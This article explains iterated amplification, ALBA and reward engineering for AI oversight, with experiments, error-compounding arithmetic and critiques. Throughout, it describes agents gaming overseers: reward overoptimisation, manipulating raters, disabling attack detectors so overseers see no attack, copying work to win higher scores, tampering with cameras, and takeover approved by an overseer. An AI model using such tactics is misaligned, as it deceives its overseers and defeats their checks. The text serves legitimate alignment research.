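# Reinforcement learning in iterated amplification: how a learned overseer sets the reward

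## Iterated amplification and two ways to train the next model

Iterated amplification is a method for training AI systems on tasks that are too hard for a person to do, or even judge, alone. In each round, a person and several copies of the current model work on a problem together, and the next model learns from what this slower but more capable team produces. The new model then replaces the old one in the team for the next round. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) set out the method and reported the first experiments with it, conducted at OpenAI.

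Building the team is called amplification, and training a single fast model from the team is called distillation, so the method is also known as iterated distillation and amplification. Deep Cogito's *Cogito v1 Preview* (2025) uses the term to describe how the company trained a family of open language models. In distillation, the next model can either learn to reproduce the team's answers or produce its own answers for the team to score. In the second case, reinforcement learning pushes the model towards answers that score well. The model can then only become as good as the scores, which come partly from a trained model with its own faults.

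Any machine-learning system needs a training signal, a measure of how well it is doing. A program can supply one for the game of Go by counting the score, and people can supply one for image recognition or driving by demonstrating the task or rating what the system does. Christiano and colleagues had harder tasks in mind, and their main example was designing a public transit system. No single person can take in enough of such a design to judge whether it is good, and evidence about how it works in practice arrives about ten years late. Engineers usually respond by rewarding a measurable proxy, but this can go badly wrong under strong optimisation. For example, a system that maximises the satisfaction its users report may end up manipulating them into giving high ratings. Amplification tries to provide a better signal by splitting the hard judgement into pieces that people can handle.

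### Policies, rewards and reward models

In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts itself to increase its rewards. It chooses actions using a policy, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action in a given situation. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrates this with a thermostat. The situation is the temperature of the room, the actions are heater on and heater off, and the reward is 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. At first the thermostat switches at random. Over many trials, heating a cold room brings more reward than heating a warm one, so the policy becomes more likely to turn the heater on when the room is cold, without anyone having written that rule.

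For a language model, the situation is a prompt and the action is the whole answer, which usually receives one score. The next prompt does not depend on that answer, so each prompt and its answer form a complete trial.

A thermometer is enough to reward a thermostat. No instrument measures whether a simulated robot has done a good backflip, though most people know one when they see it. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, turned that ability into a reward. Their system showed a person two short clips of the robot and asked which was better. A neural network, the reward model, learned to give each moment of behaviour a reward such that the totals accounted for the person's choices. If the predicted rewards in the two clips add up to R₁ and R₂, then

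P(person prefers clip 1) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

Two clips with equal totals are equally likely to be chosen, and a clip that leads by 2 has about an 88% chance. Training adjusts the predicted rewards so that these probabilities fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. Meanwhile, an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm trains the policy to maximize predicted reward, and the person compares new clips of the changed policy.

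Researchers use a reward model because reinforcement learning can take thousands of hours of experience, far more than anyone could score. With the reward model doing the routine scoring, people judged less than 1% of the agent's interactions. On eight simulated robotics tasks, training with 700 human comparisons nearly matched training on the tasks' real reward functions, though results on Atari games were more mixed. The backflip took about 900 comparisons and less than an hour of human time.

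Developers later applied the same method to language models, using pairs of answers instead of pairs of clips, and it had the same weakness. A reward model only approximates what people want, and a policy trained hard enough against it will exploit its errors. Lambert's examples are long, confident answers that score well without being more helpful, and rare tokens (fragments of text) that a policy repeats because a quirk of the reward model favours them. The predicted reward keeps rising while the real quality peaks and then falls. This is called overoptimisation, and Lambert regards it as unavoidable whenever the reward is a learned model.

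The usual brake is the KL penalty, which most such training still used in 2026. It subtracts from the score of each answer a charge for straying from the model's starting point:

reward = score − β × (log π(y|x) − log π₀(y|x))

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the policy now gives to answer y for prompt x, π₀(y|x) is the probability that a frozen copy from before the training gives it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Averaged over the policy's own answers, the bracket equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, which gives the penalty its name. If training has made an answer a thousand times more likely, the penalty for that answer is about 6.9β. Gibberish that the reward model scores highly was usually very improbable before training, so making it likely incurs a large penalty. The penalty limits how far the policy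 can exploit a bad score, but it doesn't make the score more accurate.

### The amplification loop

Learning from comparisons works as long as the person can tell which of two things is better, and amplification is meant for cases where they can't. Christiano and colleagues write H for the person, X for the model in training, and Amplify(X) for H working with several copies of X (their full notation also includes H). To answer a question, H names a subquestion that would help, a copy of X answers it, and H reads the answer before naming the next one. After a fixed number of subquestions, H writes the final answer. X then trains on the original question paired with that answer.

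Permutation powering, one of the paper's test tasks, shows the steps exactly. A permutation σ is a table that sends each of 64 items to an item of its own. The question is where item x ends up after 13 passes through the table, written σ¹³(x). H's method is to halve the number of passes:

1. Thirteen passes are six, then six more, then one. H asks a copy of X for σ⁶(x) and receives y.
2. H asks a copy of X for σ⁶(y) and receives z.
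3. H looks up σ(z) in the table. The system always answers such single lookups correctly, without using X.
4. The result of the lookup is the final answer. X trains to give it directly when asked for σ¹³(x), and the intermediate steps drop out.

Six passes split in the same way into three and three, and H can do three passes by lookups alone. At the start of training, when X answers at random, H gets only the second and third powers right. Once X learns to copy those answers, the team can manage the fourth to seventh powers. X then learns these too, and so on up to the sixty-third. Each round involves only one level of splitting, because the copies of X answer in a single step, but the depth builds up over the rounds. Errors can build up too. If X is wrong about either of the six-pass questions, the team will usually give X a wrong answer to learn from.

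Human attention is scarce, so a second model, H′, learns to imitate how H chooses subquestions and combines the answers. H′ then stands in for H when the team produces training data for X. H′ has to keep learning from H throughout training because X, which supplies the answers H′ responds to, keeps changing.

For real tasks, the hope is that people can split up problems they cannot solve. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) gives the example of defending a network of servers and routers. A person could divide this into attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how the two might interact, then keep dividing until they reach questions such as whether one line in a log file looks suspicious. The team need not be efficient, because X can still learn from ten copies of itself that together do only slightly better than one.

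Nothing outside the loop defines a good answer. In the transit example, someone has to decide how much a cheaper design may inconvenience riders, and that decision enters only through how H weighs the subanswers. Christiano and colleagues wanted X to learn such value judgements along with the skill. Human judgement therefore reaches the later models through a long chain of subanswers, most of which no person has checked.

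### The 2018 experiment

The experiment was a good deal more modest than the proposal. It used five algorithmic tasks:

- permutation powering
- working out a variable from a chain of up to 64 assignments
- adding up a function over all inputs that match a wildcard pattern
- finding the distance between two points in a directed graph
- finding the label attached to the part of a graph that contains a given point

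A short hand-written program did the splitting in place of the person. For comparison, the team also trained models by supervised learning on the true answers, which the amplified models never saw.

Amplification solved all five tasks, needing at most modestly more training steps than supervised learning. The authors aimed to come close to supervised learning with much less information, and did not expect amplification to be faster. Supervised learning needed tens of millions of labelled examples. Amplification needed examples of how to split a question, which the authors number in the tens of thousands, with counts per task from 6,000 for the chained assignments to 24,000 for shortest paths. It also used about twice as much computation per question. Producing one training answer means calling X and H′ between three and ten times, and each answer was used for about ten training passes, so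 generating the data took roughly as much computation as learning from it.

The copies of X in the team used a running average of X's parameters over about 1,000 batches of training instead of its current parameters. In early trials, this made the process more stable. The choice is relevant to every later scheme in which a model helps to train its own successor.

On these tasks, a model could learn from a target built partly out of its own answers without the training becoming unstable, which was not obvious beforehand. The saving in examples is weaker evidence, because a fixed rule for halving a number is about as easy to imitate as human work gets. Christiano and colleagues expected realistic tasks to need far more examples, and they said the experiments did not show whether people can split up interesting real problems. OpenAI described the idea as being in its very early stages.

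### Copying an answer or maximising a score

The simplification that matters most here is that X learned by supervised prediction, training to give the same answer as the team. "Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts" suggests that many important applications would probably instead involve learning a reward function from the amplified system and training X to maximise it. Christiano had sketched a scheme of that kind, called ALBA, in 2016.

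The two versions still go by the names Hubinger (2020) gave them in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*. In imitative amplification, X trains to match what Amplify(X) would answer, while in approval-based amplification it trains to maximise Amplify(X)'s approval. The second version amounts to the 2017 comparison method with the amplified team replacing the human judge. X proposes an answer, and the team examines and scores it, with copies of X helping on the subquestions. A reward model may learn to predict those scores, so that the team has to examine only a fraction of the answers.

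Training for approval is attractive because judging is often easier than producing. A team that could never have drawn up the best transit plan may still recognise that one plan beats another, in which case X can learn to make better plans than the team would have written. Hubinger also warns that a model trained for approval gains directly from anything that fools the overseer into approving, including ideas that sound convincing but are worthless. In the 2018 experiment, X gained nothing by fooling the team because it was trained only to predict the team's answer, so the results provide little evidence about how the loop behaves when X trains for a score.

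Schemes that train on an overseer's score differ in who or what gives the score, what the scorer can see, whether it changes as the policy improves, what ties it to human judgement, and how it fails. The 2017 experiments involved no amplification, so they are a useful baseline.

In Christiano and colleagues' experiments, the score came from the reward model, in practice an average over several networks. The model was trained on human comparisons of clips lasting one to two seconds. Most comparisons came from contractors who had read a one- or two-sentence description of each task. On the Atari game Qbert, the agent that learned from human comparisons never got past the first level, and Christiano and colleagues suspected that short clips of the game are confusing. The robotics tasks' own reward functions also penalised large torques, the twisting forces at a robot's joints, which people cannot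 see directly in a video.

The reward model did change along with the policy, since new comparisons kept arriving throughout training. Another experiment fitted it only to comparisons from the beginning of training. The clips in those comparisons came from a policy that could hardly play, and the resulting reward model captured only part of the true reward. In the table-tennis game Pong, some agents trained against it learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and they kept up extremely long rallies by repeating the same sequence of shots.

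## ALBA: a sequence of overseers that set each other's rewards

The Pong agents needed only fresh comparisons to improve, because people can tell good Pong from bad. ALBA, a scheme Paul Christiano described in a February 2016 blog post, is for agents that have become too capable for people to judge. A person scores only the first agent. That agent, given far more time to think, scores a second, better agent, which then scores a third, and so on.

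The scheme alternates between two kinds of system. The agents A₁, A₂, A₃ and so on are fast policies that learn by reinforcement learning. The overseers B₀, B₁, B₂ and so on are slow systems that score what the agents do. B₀ is a person, and two rules produce everything else:

- When Aₙ takes action a in situation s, its reward is Bₙ₋₁(s, a, record), where the record shows the computation that led Aₙ to choose a.
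- Bₙ is Aₙ itself, running for many steps with an external memory to keep notes in.

Suppose A₂ is learning to defend a computer network and proposes closing a port. A₁ on its own would give a quick opinion. B₁ is A₁ working on the question for, say, a thousand steps. It can list the services that use the port, check them one by one, note the results, and look through the record to see what A₂ considered before giving a score. Once A₂ has learned to earn good scores, it acts in a single step, and B₂ is A₂ working for a thousand steps.

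The team in the 2018 paper included a person or a model imitating one, but B₁ includes neither. Human judgement enters ALBA through the scores that train A₁. The rest of the process depends on A₁ having learned what the person wanted well enough to judge actions the person never saw.

Because Bₙ₋₁ comes from an earlier agent, no agent has a hand in its own reward. In 2017 Christiano considered collapsing the sequence into a single agent that trains and helps to set the reward at the same time, which would be cheaper and closer to ordinary practice. The danger is that the agent learns to manipulate the reward, and the manipulated reward then favours more manipulation. One way out is for the overseer to consult an old version of the agent, which quietly brings the sequence back. (The running average in the 2018 experiment worked in a similar way.)

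### One decision at a time

Reinforcement learning usually adds up the rewards over a whole episode, so a Pong agent can accept a bad position now to win a point later. ALBA treats each decision as a separate one-step problem, so Aₙ tries to maximise only the score of its current action.

Part of the reason is that some consequences arrive too late to learn from. A decision to fund basic science might improve cancer treatment in forty years, and training can't wait that long. The overseer therefore has to predict what the action will lead to, judge how good that would be, and put both into the score straight away. It may look at any available short-term results first.

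The other attraction is that an agent with no stake in later scores has no incentive to use its current action to make those scores easier to earn, for instance by winning the overseer's trust. Experiments with a training method called MONA later tested a similar idea. ALBA's restriction is a form of episodic reinforcement learning in which each episode is a single decision. Arbital's *Problem: safe AI from episodic RL*, a page from Christiano's writings on AI control, assumes a learner that maximises its performance in each episode independently. Most existing algorithms already do this or need only small changes, such as resetting the learner between episodes.

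The tradeoff is that A₁ can weigh long-term consequences only as well as the person who scores it, however good it becomes at finding actions that person likes. Surpassing that person's foresight requires a better overseer, so the scheme needs B₁ and its successors.

### Paying for the overseer

An overseer that thinks for longer than the agent also uses more computation. If it uses ten times as much per decision, it must score fewer than one decision in ten for scoring to take less computation than acting. The thousand-step overseer would have to score fewer than one in a thousand.

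Christiano wanted the total overhead to be small, because developers who skipped the oversight would otherwise get ahead. He thought even a tenfold slowdown would almost certainly make the approach fail. In his 2017 example of an acceptable overhead, learning from the overseer's rewards might need 10% more training than usual. Consulting the overseer on one action in 10,000 would add another 10% if the overseer used a thousand times as much compute as the agent.

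The computation an overseer needs does not have to multiply from one level to the next, because B₃ is a long run of A₃ rather than of B₂. If the agents are all of similar size, a score takes about a thousand agent steps at every level. Without the fast agents in between, three levels of thousand-step deliberation would take a billion steps. Training a whole series of agents takes extra time, but if each takes a fifth as long to train as the next, all the earlier ones together add only 25% to the last one's training time.

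Even so, most actions go unscored, and an ordinary algorithm learns nothing from them. Christiano's answer was semi-supervised reinforcement learning. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a paper he co-wrote a few months after the ALBA post, defines it as reinforcement learning in which the agent sees its reward on only a small fraction of steps or episodes, while its performance on all of them counts. The scored episodes can be a random sample, or the agent can ask for scores where it would learn the most from them. An agent that ignored the unscored episodes would learn very slowly. The aim is to learn almost as fast, and as robustly, as if every episode had a score.

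The paper's running example is an office-cleaning robot whose real reward is a person's detailed inspection. The robot could learn that the answer to "is the room clean?" predicts the inspection result well, and later that a check for visible dirt predicts it nearly as well with even less effort. It could then practise using these easier signals and request an inspection only occasionally. Sweeping a mess under the rug would make the room look clean without improving the inspection score. This would break the correlation the robot relies on, so a robot trying to maximize the real reward would avoid it.

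One technique listed in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* is to train a model to predict the missing rewards, much as the reward model did in the 2017 experiments. This would bring back the problem of a policy maximising a learned approximation of its overseer. Here the overseer is itself a learned system, and the few scores it can provide may not contain enough information to correct the approximation where it is wrong.

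### The induction and its weakest step

Christiano's case for ALBA is an argument by induction, like the proof that a row of dominoes will fall. He calls an agent "aligned at capacity c" if, for every input, it tries to do what people want and has competence c. Two lemmas then carry alignment up the sequence:

1. The oversight lemma: if Bₙ₋₁ is aligned and sufficiently more capable than Aₙ, training Aₙ on its rewards produces an aligned agent.
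2. The bootstrapping lemma: if Aₙ is aligned, running it for a long time with external memory produces an overseer Bₙ that is still aligned and is capable enough to train Aₙ₊₁.

The person B₀ is aligned by assumption. The oversight lemma then implies that A₁ is aligned, the bootstrapping lemma implies that B₁ is aligned, and so on for as long as each overseer stays more capable than the next agent. Christiano argued for these lemmas only informally, and wrote in 2017 that nobody had yet formalised the two main claims behind this kind of scheme.

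He says the weakest step is in the oversight lemma. Aₙ picks the action that the overseer rates highest, and an action can get the top rating because it is excellent or because the overseer missed a flaw in it. Suppose, for illustration, that one possible action in a thousand is harmful but looks perfect to the overseer. An agent that acted at random would rarely choose one, but an agent that searched ten thousand actions for the best score would probably have about ten of them to choose from.

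Christiano hopes that the overseer will be more capable than the agent and can use the record to learn what the agent knows about its action. Learning this is the problem of informed oversight. Arbital's *Informed oversight* says it can be hard to reward an agent properly even when the overseer is smarter than the agent. The problem can arise even if the agent isn't trying to deceive the overseer. Training reinforces whatever scores well, so it can favour a line of thought that happens to trigger a mistake in the overseer, and the record of that thought would look innocent.

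### How errors grow

The induction assumes that an agent is either aligned or not. Real agents would be aligned most of the time, and a small failure rate can grow quickly. CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, gives the example of a model that misbehaves 1% of the time. If a result depends on ten of its decisions and any bad decision ruins it, the result is bad 9.6% of the time.

In ALBA the error rate would grow in every round. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that A₁ errs on 0.1% of inputs, each overseer calls its agent 20 times, and any one bad call spoils the result. B₁ is then right with probability 0.999²⁰, or about 98%, and errs on about 2% of inputs. If A₂ learns to err as often as B₁, B₂ is right with probability 0.98²⁰ and errs on about 33%. After another round, B₃ is wrong almost every time.

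Those assumptions are harsh, and reinforcement learning has some protection that imitation lacks. An agent that imitates an overseer with a 1% failure rate will tend to reproduce the failures. But if the agent instead maximises the overseer's score, Christiano pointed out, a random 1% failure rate shifts the average reward by only about 0.01. For example, a terrible action that should score 0 but gets a 1 once in a hundred times averages 0.01, and a good action still scores much higher. This protection works only when the failures are random. If the overseer wrongly gives a particular action a 1 every time, the agent is rewarded for choosing it.

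In October 2016, Christiano proposed handling random failures by having copies of the agent vote. Three copies discuss a decision, each proposes an action, and each marks all the proposals it approves of. The system then picks at random among the proposals with the most approvals. If each copy fails independently with probability ε, the probability that two or more fail is about 3ε². When only one fails, the other two can outvote it, as long as they can recognise a good proposal.

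Voting changes the illustration greatly. In the middle row below, a vote among three copies replaces every call, assuming that two good copies always outvote a bad one. In the last row, all three copies make one in ten of their errors together.

| Each of the 20 calls is | B₁ errs on | B₂ errs on |
|---|---|---|
| a single copy | 2% | 33% |
| a vote of three, errors independent | 0.006% | 0.00002% |
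| a vote of three, one error in ten shared | 0.2% | 0.4% |

When errors are independent, voting lowers the error rate by more than the 20 calls raise it, so later overseers are more reliable than earlier ones. If a tenth of the errors are shared, the failure rate roughly doubles every round, because voting removes nearly all the separate errors but none of the shared ones, and the 20 calls multiply the remaining error rate by 20. On these assumptions, voting can hold the error rate steady only if fewer than one error in 20 is shared.

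Voting is also harder when a task has more than one good answer. If an agent picks at random among 99 good answers and one bad one, and the copies can't agree on which good answer to prefer, the failure rate stays at 1% however many copies vote. Over a series of decisions, the copies also need a common plan, because choosing one copy's first move may commit the others to a strategy that only that copy understands. Finally, a faulty copy that is much smarter than the others could swing the vote towards whichever of their proposals has a flaw they missed.

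Shared errors are still the most serious difficulty, and Christiano anticipated it. In *Universality and security amplification*, he imagines a clever argument that would persuade a copy of himself to sabotage the whole collaboration. Showing the argument to ten copies wouldn't help, because it would persuade all of them. He calls such an input an attack, and reducing the number of possible attacks is a separate problem from reducing random failures. He once thought that breaking tasks into very small pieces might solve it, but later concluded that this approach couldn't work on its own.

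Today's language models make it possible to measure how much errors overlap. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the relevant formula. If each of N voters is right with probability p, and ρ is the average correlation between any two of them, the variance of the share of voters who are right is

p(1 − p)/N × (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

As voters join, the variance shrinks towards zero if ρ = 0, but it never falls below p(1 − p)ρ if ρ is positive. N correlated voters give the same variance as N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones.

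*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.21 among the errors of ten language-model judges. The formula makes those ten equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges, matching the paper's own estimate. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to fewer than five independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine judges from seven model families on natural language inference (roughly, deciding whether one statement follows from another). The panel did not do meaningfully better than its best single member. More sophisticated ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap to what independent judges would have achieved.

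These panels had the advantage of combining different models, whereas ALBA's voters would be copies of one model with identical training. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found substantially more overlap in errors between models from the same developer, and also between models that were individually more accurate. Average correlation alone doesn't determine how well a vote will work, because, as Hossain and colleagues also found, it matters whether most judges share an error or only a small group does. But a voting scheme that needs voters to share almost no errors is unlikely to work well with copies.

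### Can an agent be aligned "at a capacity"?

Stuart Armstrong, another alignment researcher, thought ALBA might do well in practice but doubted that the induction made sense. In his example, a reward r matches human happiness perfectly in ordinary circumstances and in the few unusual ones that people think to test. At best, each round passes r on intact. Eventually some Aₙ is powerful enough to take over, and its overseer approves because both maximise r. Aₙ then pushes the world far outside ordinary circumstances, where r is no longer related to human happiness.

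The agents' goals did not drift in this story. One could say that the failure occurred at Aₙ, but also that it had already occurred at A₁ or with the person at the start, and that nobody could have noticed it while the agents were weak. Armstrong concluded that calling an agent "aligned" has no clear meaning without considering what the agent can do.

Christiano replied that an aligned agent is one that tries its best to do what people want, and that the phrase never referred to matching a reward in everyday situations. If it is obvious to people that maximising r would take control away from them, an agent that does so anyway has stopped trying to help. He also denied that helping requires a full account of human values. A person can sincerely try to help someone, even an alien, without knowing what they really want.

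The unresolved issue between them was generalisation. Christiano accepted that a trained system might behave catastrophically in situations unlike its training, and Armstrong said that this probably summed up his whole objection. Christiano saw it as a general problem of reliable machine learning, which could arise even with a perfect reward and which researchers could study separately. Separating the problems is fair, but the induction then depends on someone solving generalisation, because the oversight lemma requires agents that keep trying to help in situations that no overseer ever scored.

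*Current thoughts on Paul Christano's research agenda* is more sympathetic, and finds a different weakness. It accepts as plausible that an agent with more time makes a better overseer and that the overseer can understand the agent, but objects that these claims are hard to test or prove without a detailed model of why they should be true. The essay adds that ALBA covers only systems that work by learning, not those that rely on search or logic. Christiano agreed with much of this. He didn't expect a formal proof, but hoped for an argument from empirical assumptions supported by very good evidence. He thought learning was the most urgent case and that planning could be added later without much trouble. In 2017 he put the chance that the basic strategy would eventually work for state-of-the-art agents of the kind he was considering at perhaps as high as 50%.

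### Yudkowsky's objection to the whole scheme

Eliezer Yudkowsky did not think any version of the scheme would work. His critique, which included Christiano's replies, appeared in May 2018 on the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he co-founded (MIRI (2018)). He wrote that whenever he raised a problem, Christiano had an answer that seemed to make some other problem worse, and Yudkowsky could see no single set of choices that solved them all.

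Yudkowsky used a thought experiment to challenge the bootstrapping lemma, arguing that a system built from well-meaning parts may not be well-meaning as a whole. He imagined a huge office of well-meaning people who each work for one day, arriving with a knowledge of arithmetic and able to learn some algebra by evening. By passing symbols around according to rules, they might be able to invent Hessian-free optimisation, a way of training neural networks that takes real calculus to understand. But nobody in the office would understand what it was making, so their good intentions would not affect whether it was used well or badly.

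Christiano said that he had never argued they did. He thought misalignment comes from particular optimisation pressures. The plan was to start with weak agents free of the harmful pressures, combine them without adding any, and repeat. He thought experiments would have to settle whether hard thinking can be split up in that way. The experiments reported later that year left the question open.

Yudkowsky also asked what keeps the process on course. The Go program AlphaGo could improve by learning from its own searches because the rules of Go determine who has won. A network that learned from the answers it gave after running for longer would have no such check, and the quality of those answers would limit how far it could improve. Christiano conceded that amplification can do no better than a person thinking for an arbitrarily long time. He expected people to reach good enough answers eventually,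 even if each of them had only a short time to work.

Yudkowsky expected that a system rewarded for making a group of people output large numbers that signal approval would hack the people if it were much smarter than them. Checking a result also tells the overseer little about what else is in it. It's easy to confirm that a program solves a Rubik's Cube, but much harder to confirm that it does nothing else, such as using the computer's memory chips to send out a mobile-phone signal. Yudkowsky allowed that a perfect imitation of a trustworthy person would avoid this, but he thought that building one would take a system that was already dangerously intelligent.

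Christiano agreed that perfect imitation was out of reach and did not rely on it. To deal with hidden side effects, he proposed using a smarter overseer with insight into the agent's thinking to recognise harmful actions, and other techniques to search for the situations in which an agent was most likely to behave badly. He considered both to be hard, unsolved problems, and wrote that he would be largely convinced his approach was doomed if Yudkowsky could show that either was impossible.

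## What an overseer must know to score an action

Even if an overseer is smarter than the agent and entirely trustworthy, someone still has to turn its judgement into a number. Christiano, borrowing a phrase from the researcher Daniel Dewey, called this the reward engineering problem. An agent A acts, and an evaluation procedure turns the record of A's actions into a reward between 0 and 1. The procedure can call on an overseer H, which is smarter than A and makes good decisions, as many times as necessary. The problem is to design the procedure so that A gets the highest reward by making good decisions too.

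Christiano had workable suggestions for several parts of this problem, but none for the part he considered hardest, which is that A may know things about its own action that H does not.

### From a judgement to a number

As in ALBA, the reward has to include the overseer's forecast of long-term effects. The overseer may first look at early results as evidence, but it still has to make the judgement itself. For example, a year of laboratory results would help it estimate what a research grant will eventually achieve.

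Scoring actions on an absolute scale is awkward even for a careful judge. Christiano's *Optimizing with comparisons* points out that how good an action seems depends on what else the system could have done. The scores must also be sensitive enough to reward small improvements, yet very consistent from one occasion to the next. In one of Christiano's examples, an overseer judges whether a cup of coffee is good for Alice by separately estimating her happiness a year from now with and without the coffee, then subtracting. The error in each estimate will be far larger than any effect the coffee could have.

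In a made-up example, two drafts of a letter are truly worth 70 and 71 points out of 100, and each score the overseer gives has a random error with a standard deviation of 10. The better draft gets the higher score only about 53% of the time. If the overseer instead reads the drafts side by side and estimates the difference, most of the uncertainty is common to both drafts and cancels out. When the error in that estimate has a standard deviation of half a point, the overseer picks the better draft about 98% of the time. Separate scoring would need about 800 independent scores for each draft to do as well. This advantage depends on errors in a comparison shrinking along with the difference between the options, which Christiano hoped was true but did not show.

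Christiano therefore proposed replacing the score with a function C(a, a′), which is positive when action a is better and negative when a′ is better, with C(a, a′) = −C(a′, a). Training becomes a zero-sum game in which one player proposes a and receives C(a, a′), while the other proposes a′ and receives C(a′, a). A single learner can play both sides by drawing two actions from its current policy and adjusting the policy so that the first would do better against the second. If the overseer's comparisons reflect a consistent underlying value V, so that C(a, a′) = V(a) − V(a′), playing the game well is the same as maximising V.

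Even when the comparisons are inconsistent, the game has an equilibrium, a way of playing that neither side can improve on. Suppose the overseer prefers plan P to Q, Q to R and R to P, and prefers all three to S. No plan is best, but the equilibrium is to choose P, Q and R a third of the time each and never choose S. More generally, if the equilibrium includes an action x, then for every alternative y there is some third option z against which x does better than y, so that C(x, z) > C(y, z). Christiano thought this was basically enough for most of the uses he had in mind, provided that training converges to the equilibrium at all.

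Comparing two proposals would guarantee little if both came from a learner with poor ideas, because the equilibrium rules out only actions that are clearly worse than something else the agent could think of. Comparison is also hard to combine with looking at results before scoring. Alice either drinks the coffee or doesn't, so the overseer has to guess how the other option would have gone.

### Whose units, and which decisions

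The agent will often be unsure what the overseer wants, so it needs a way to weigh the possibilities against each other. Christiano suggested measuring reward in a fixed unit, such as a dollar added to the user's bank account. The reward for choosing one action over another is then the number of dollars that would make up for the worse choice.

The unit in which the overseer scores actions affects what the agent does. Suppose there is a 99% chance that the overseer values money normally and prefers a by $10, and a 1% chance that it considers money almost worthless, so that even a mild preference for a′ is worth $10,000. Weighted by probability, the preference for a is worth $9.90 and the preference for a′ is worth $100, so the agent chooses a′ even though the overseer almost certainly prefers a. Using a basket of goods whose value varies less, such as a minute of the user's time plus 0.1%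 of the day's income, reduces the problem. When one agent serves many users, the unit also determines how much each user's interests count, which affects even whose accents the agent devotes capacity to understanding.

Decisions also differ in their stakes. Suppose one decision in 10,000 has $10,000 at stake and each of the others has $1. The small decisions matter about as much in total as the large one, but in training the agent would see thousands of rewards of about 1 and then a single reward of about 10,000. Christiano proposed importance sampling, in which the developers show the agent the high-stakes kind of decision 10,000 times as often and divide its rewards by 10,000. About half the training cases are then high-stakes, all rewards are of similar size, and each kind of decision contributes as much to the total as before.

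One reader objected that this requires knowing in advance which decisions have high stakes. The reader tentatively suggested waiting for a very large reward to appear, shrinking it, and then repeating similar cases more often. Neither approach helps much with disasters so rare that training contains almost no examples. Christiano recommended simulations for those, and wrote that he didn't think anyone really knew how to cope with them.

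Some tasks give the agent nothing to learn from at first. If it has to write an email, almost every string of characters it tries is nonsense and deserves the same terrible score. Developers usually give partial credit for promising attempts. Christiano thought they should treat this credit as a hint and phase it out during training, leaving the true reward as the goal. He would do the same with simple checks used in place of a resource-intensive overseer, such as the cleaning robot's check for visible dirt.

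### Right for all that the agent can tell

A reward built this way will still contain mistakes. By Christiano's standard, it should capture what people want "for all that the agent can tell". If two outcomes have the same expected reward, the agent should be unable to predict which one people would prefer.

Arbital puts the condition more formally. Let U(y) be how good action y really is by the overseer's values, and let B(y) be the reward the overseer gives it. The reward should be an efficient estimate of U(y) relative to the agent, which amounts to requiring, for every action y,

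E[B(y) | what the agent knows] = E[U(y) | what the agent knows]

When this holds, the action with the highest expected reward is also the best action as far as the agent can judge. An overseer that scores pictures 20 points too high or too low does no harm if the agent can't predict which. But if the agent has learned that pictures with dramatic skies score 10 points too high, it will paint dramatic skies to get the extra reward.

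This is still a goal. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (2026) sets nearly the same target for an AI system that supplies information to a buyer. The system should supply whatever a fully informed buyer would value most, given everything the system knows. The paper leaves meeting this target to future work and suggests a weaker guarantee, in which the information falls short of the ideal by no more than the cost of defending the correct information.

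### The copied picture

Christiano uses an example from art to show how a smarter overseer can fail. A has to draw an original picture but copies an existing one with a few changes. A needs only one source, while H would have to consider every picture A might have used to rule out copying. If there are a million such pictures, and H can examine a thousand for each one A looks at, H finds the source one time in a thousand.

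The overseer H can reward the wrong action even when it accounts sensibly for what it cannot check. Suppose the agent A submits a picture that would be worth 90 points if it were original and nothing if it were a copy. H cannot tell which it is, but knows that one such picture in ten is a copy, so it gives the picture 81 points, which is correct on average. A knows that this picture is a copy and is worth nothing. The best original A could draw is a plain sketch worth 60 points, so A earns more by copying.

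The computation that produced an action is evidence about the action, and A has that evidence even when H does not. Informed oversight is the problem of closing this gap, and ALBA also depends on solving it. Christiano writes that the overseer must be able to figure out "everything your agent knows about how good a proposed action is". Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from H's own behaviour, does not avoid the problem. If the inferred function scores records of what A did, it must still recognise a copied picture, as H had to.

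Wei Dai, a computer scientist who questioned Christiano closely about these proposals, did not see why original art mattered and asked for an example with higher stakes. Christiano later gave the example of an agent that protects a computer network. The overseer gives a high reward when it looks as though no attack took place. The agent therefore searches for actions that will make the overseer conclude there was no attack, such as disabling whatever would have detected one. An agent rewarded for acquiring resources could likewise convince its owner that they have wealth that doesn't exist.

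An overseer who watches every bit that crosses the network might still miss harmful traffic, because it can look like harmless traffic to anyone who doesn't know what the bits do. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote, Russell and colleagues (2024) distinguish between people not seeing what happened and not understanding it when AI systems learn from their feedback. If people see everything and choose according to the kind of formula used in the 2017 backflip experiments, their choices are enough to determine how good a course of action truly is. In practice, they see only part of what a capable agent sees and may not fully understand what they do see.

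*Eliciting latent knowledge*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano later founded, returns to the problem with an example about cameras. A model predicts what the cameras will show after a series of actions. Some actions would tamper with the cameras so that they show happy people whatever is really happening. The model's predictions depend on whether the cameras have been tampered with, so in some sense it "knows" whether they have. The problem is how to train it to report what it knows about events off screen.

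### Looking inside and asking for an explanation

Access to the agent's computation can make checking easy. If A used an attention mechanism, a component that selects which parts of its input to use, the developers can tell H which picture A looked at. H then makes one comparison instead of a million. A record of what A read from an external memory would also identify the picture. But A may have memorised the picture during training. The information is then spread across A's numerical parameters, and there is no lookup to record. Christiano thought this case would need new techniques.

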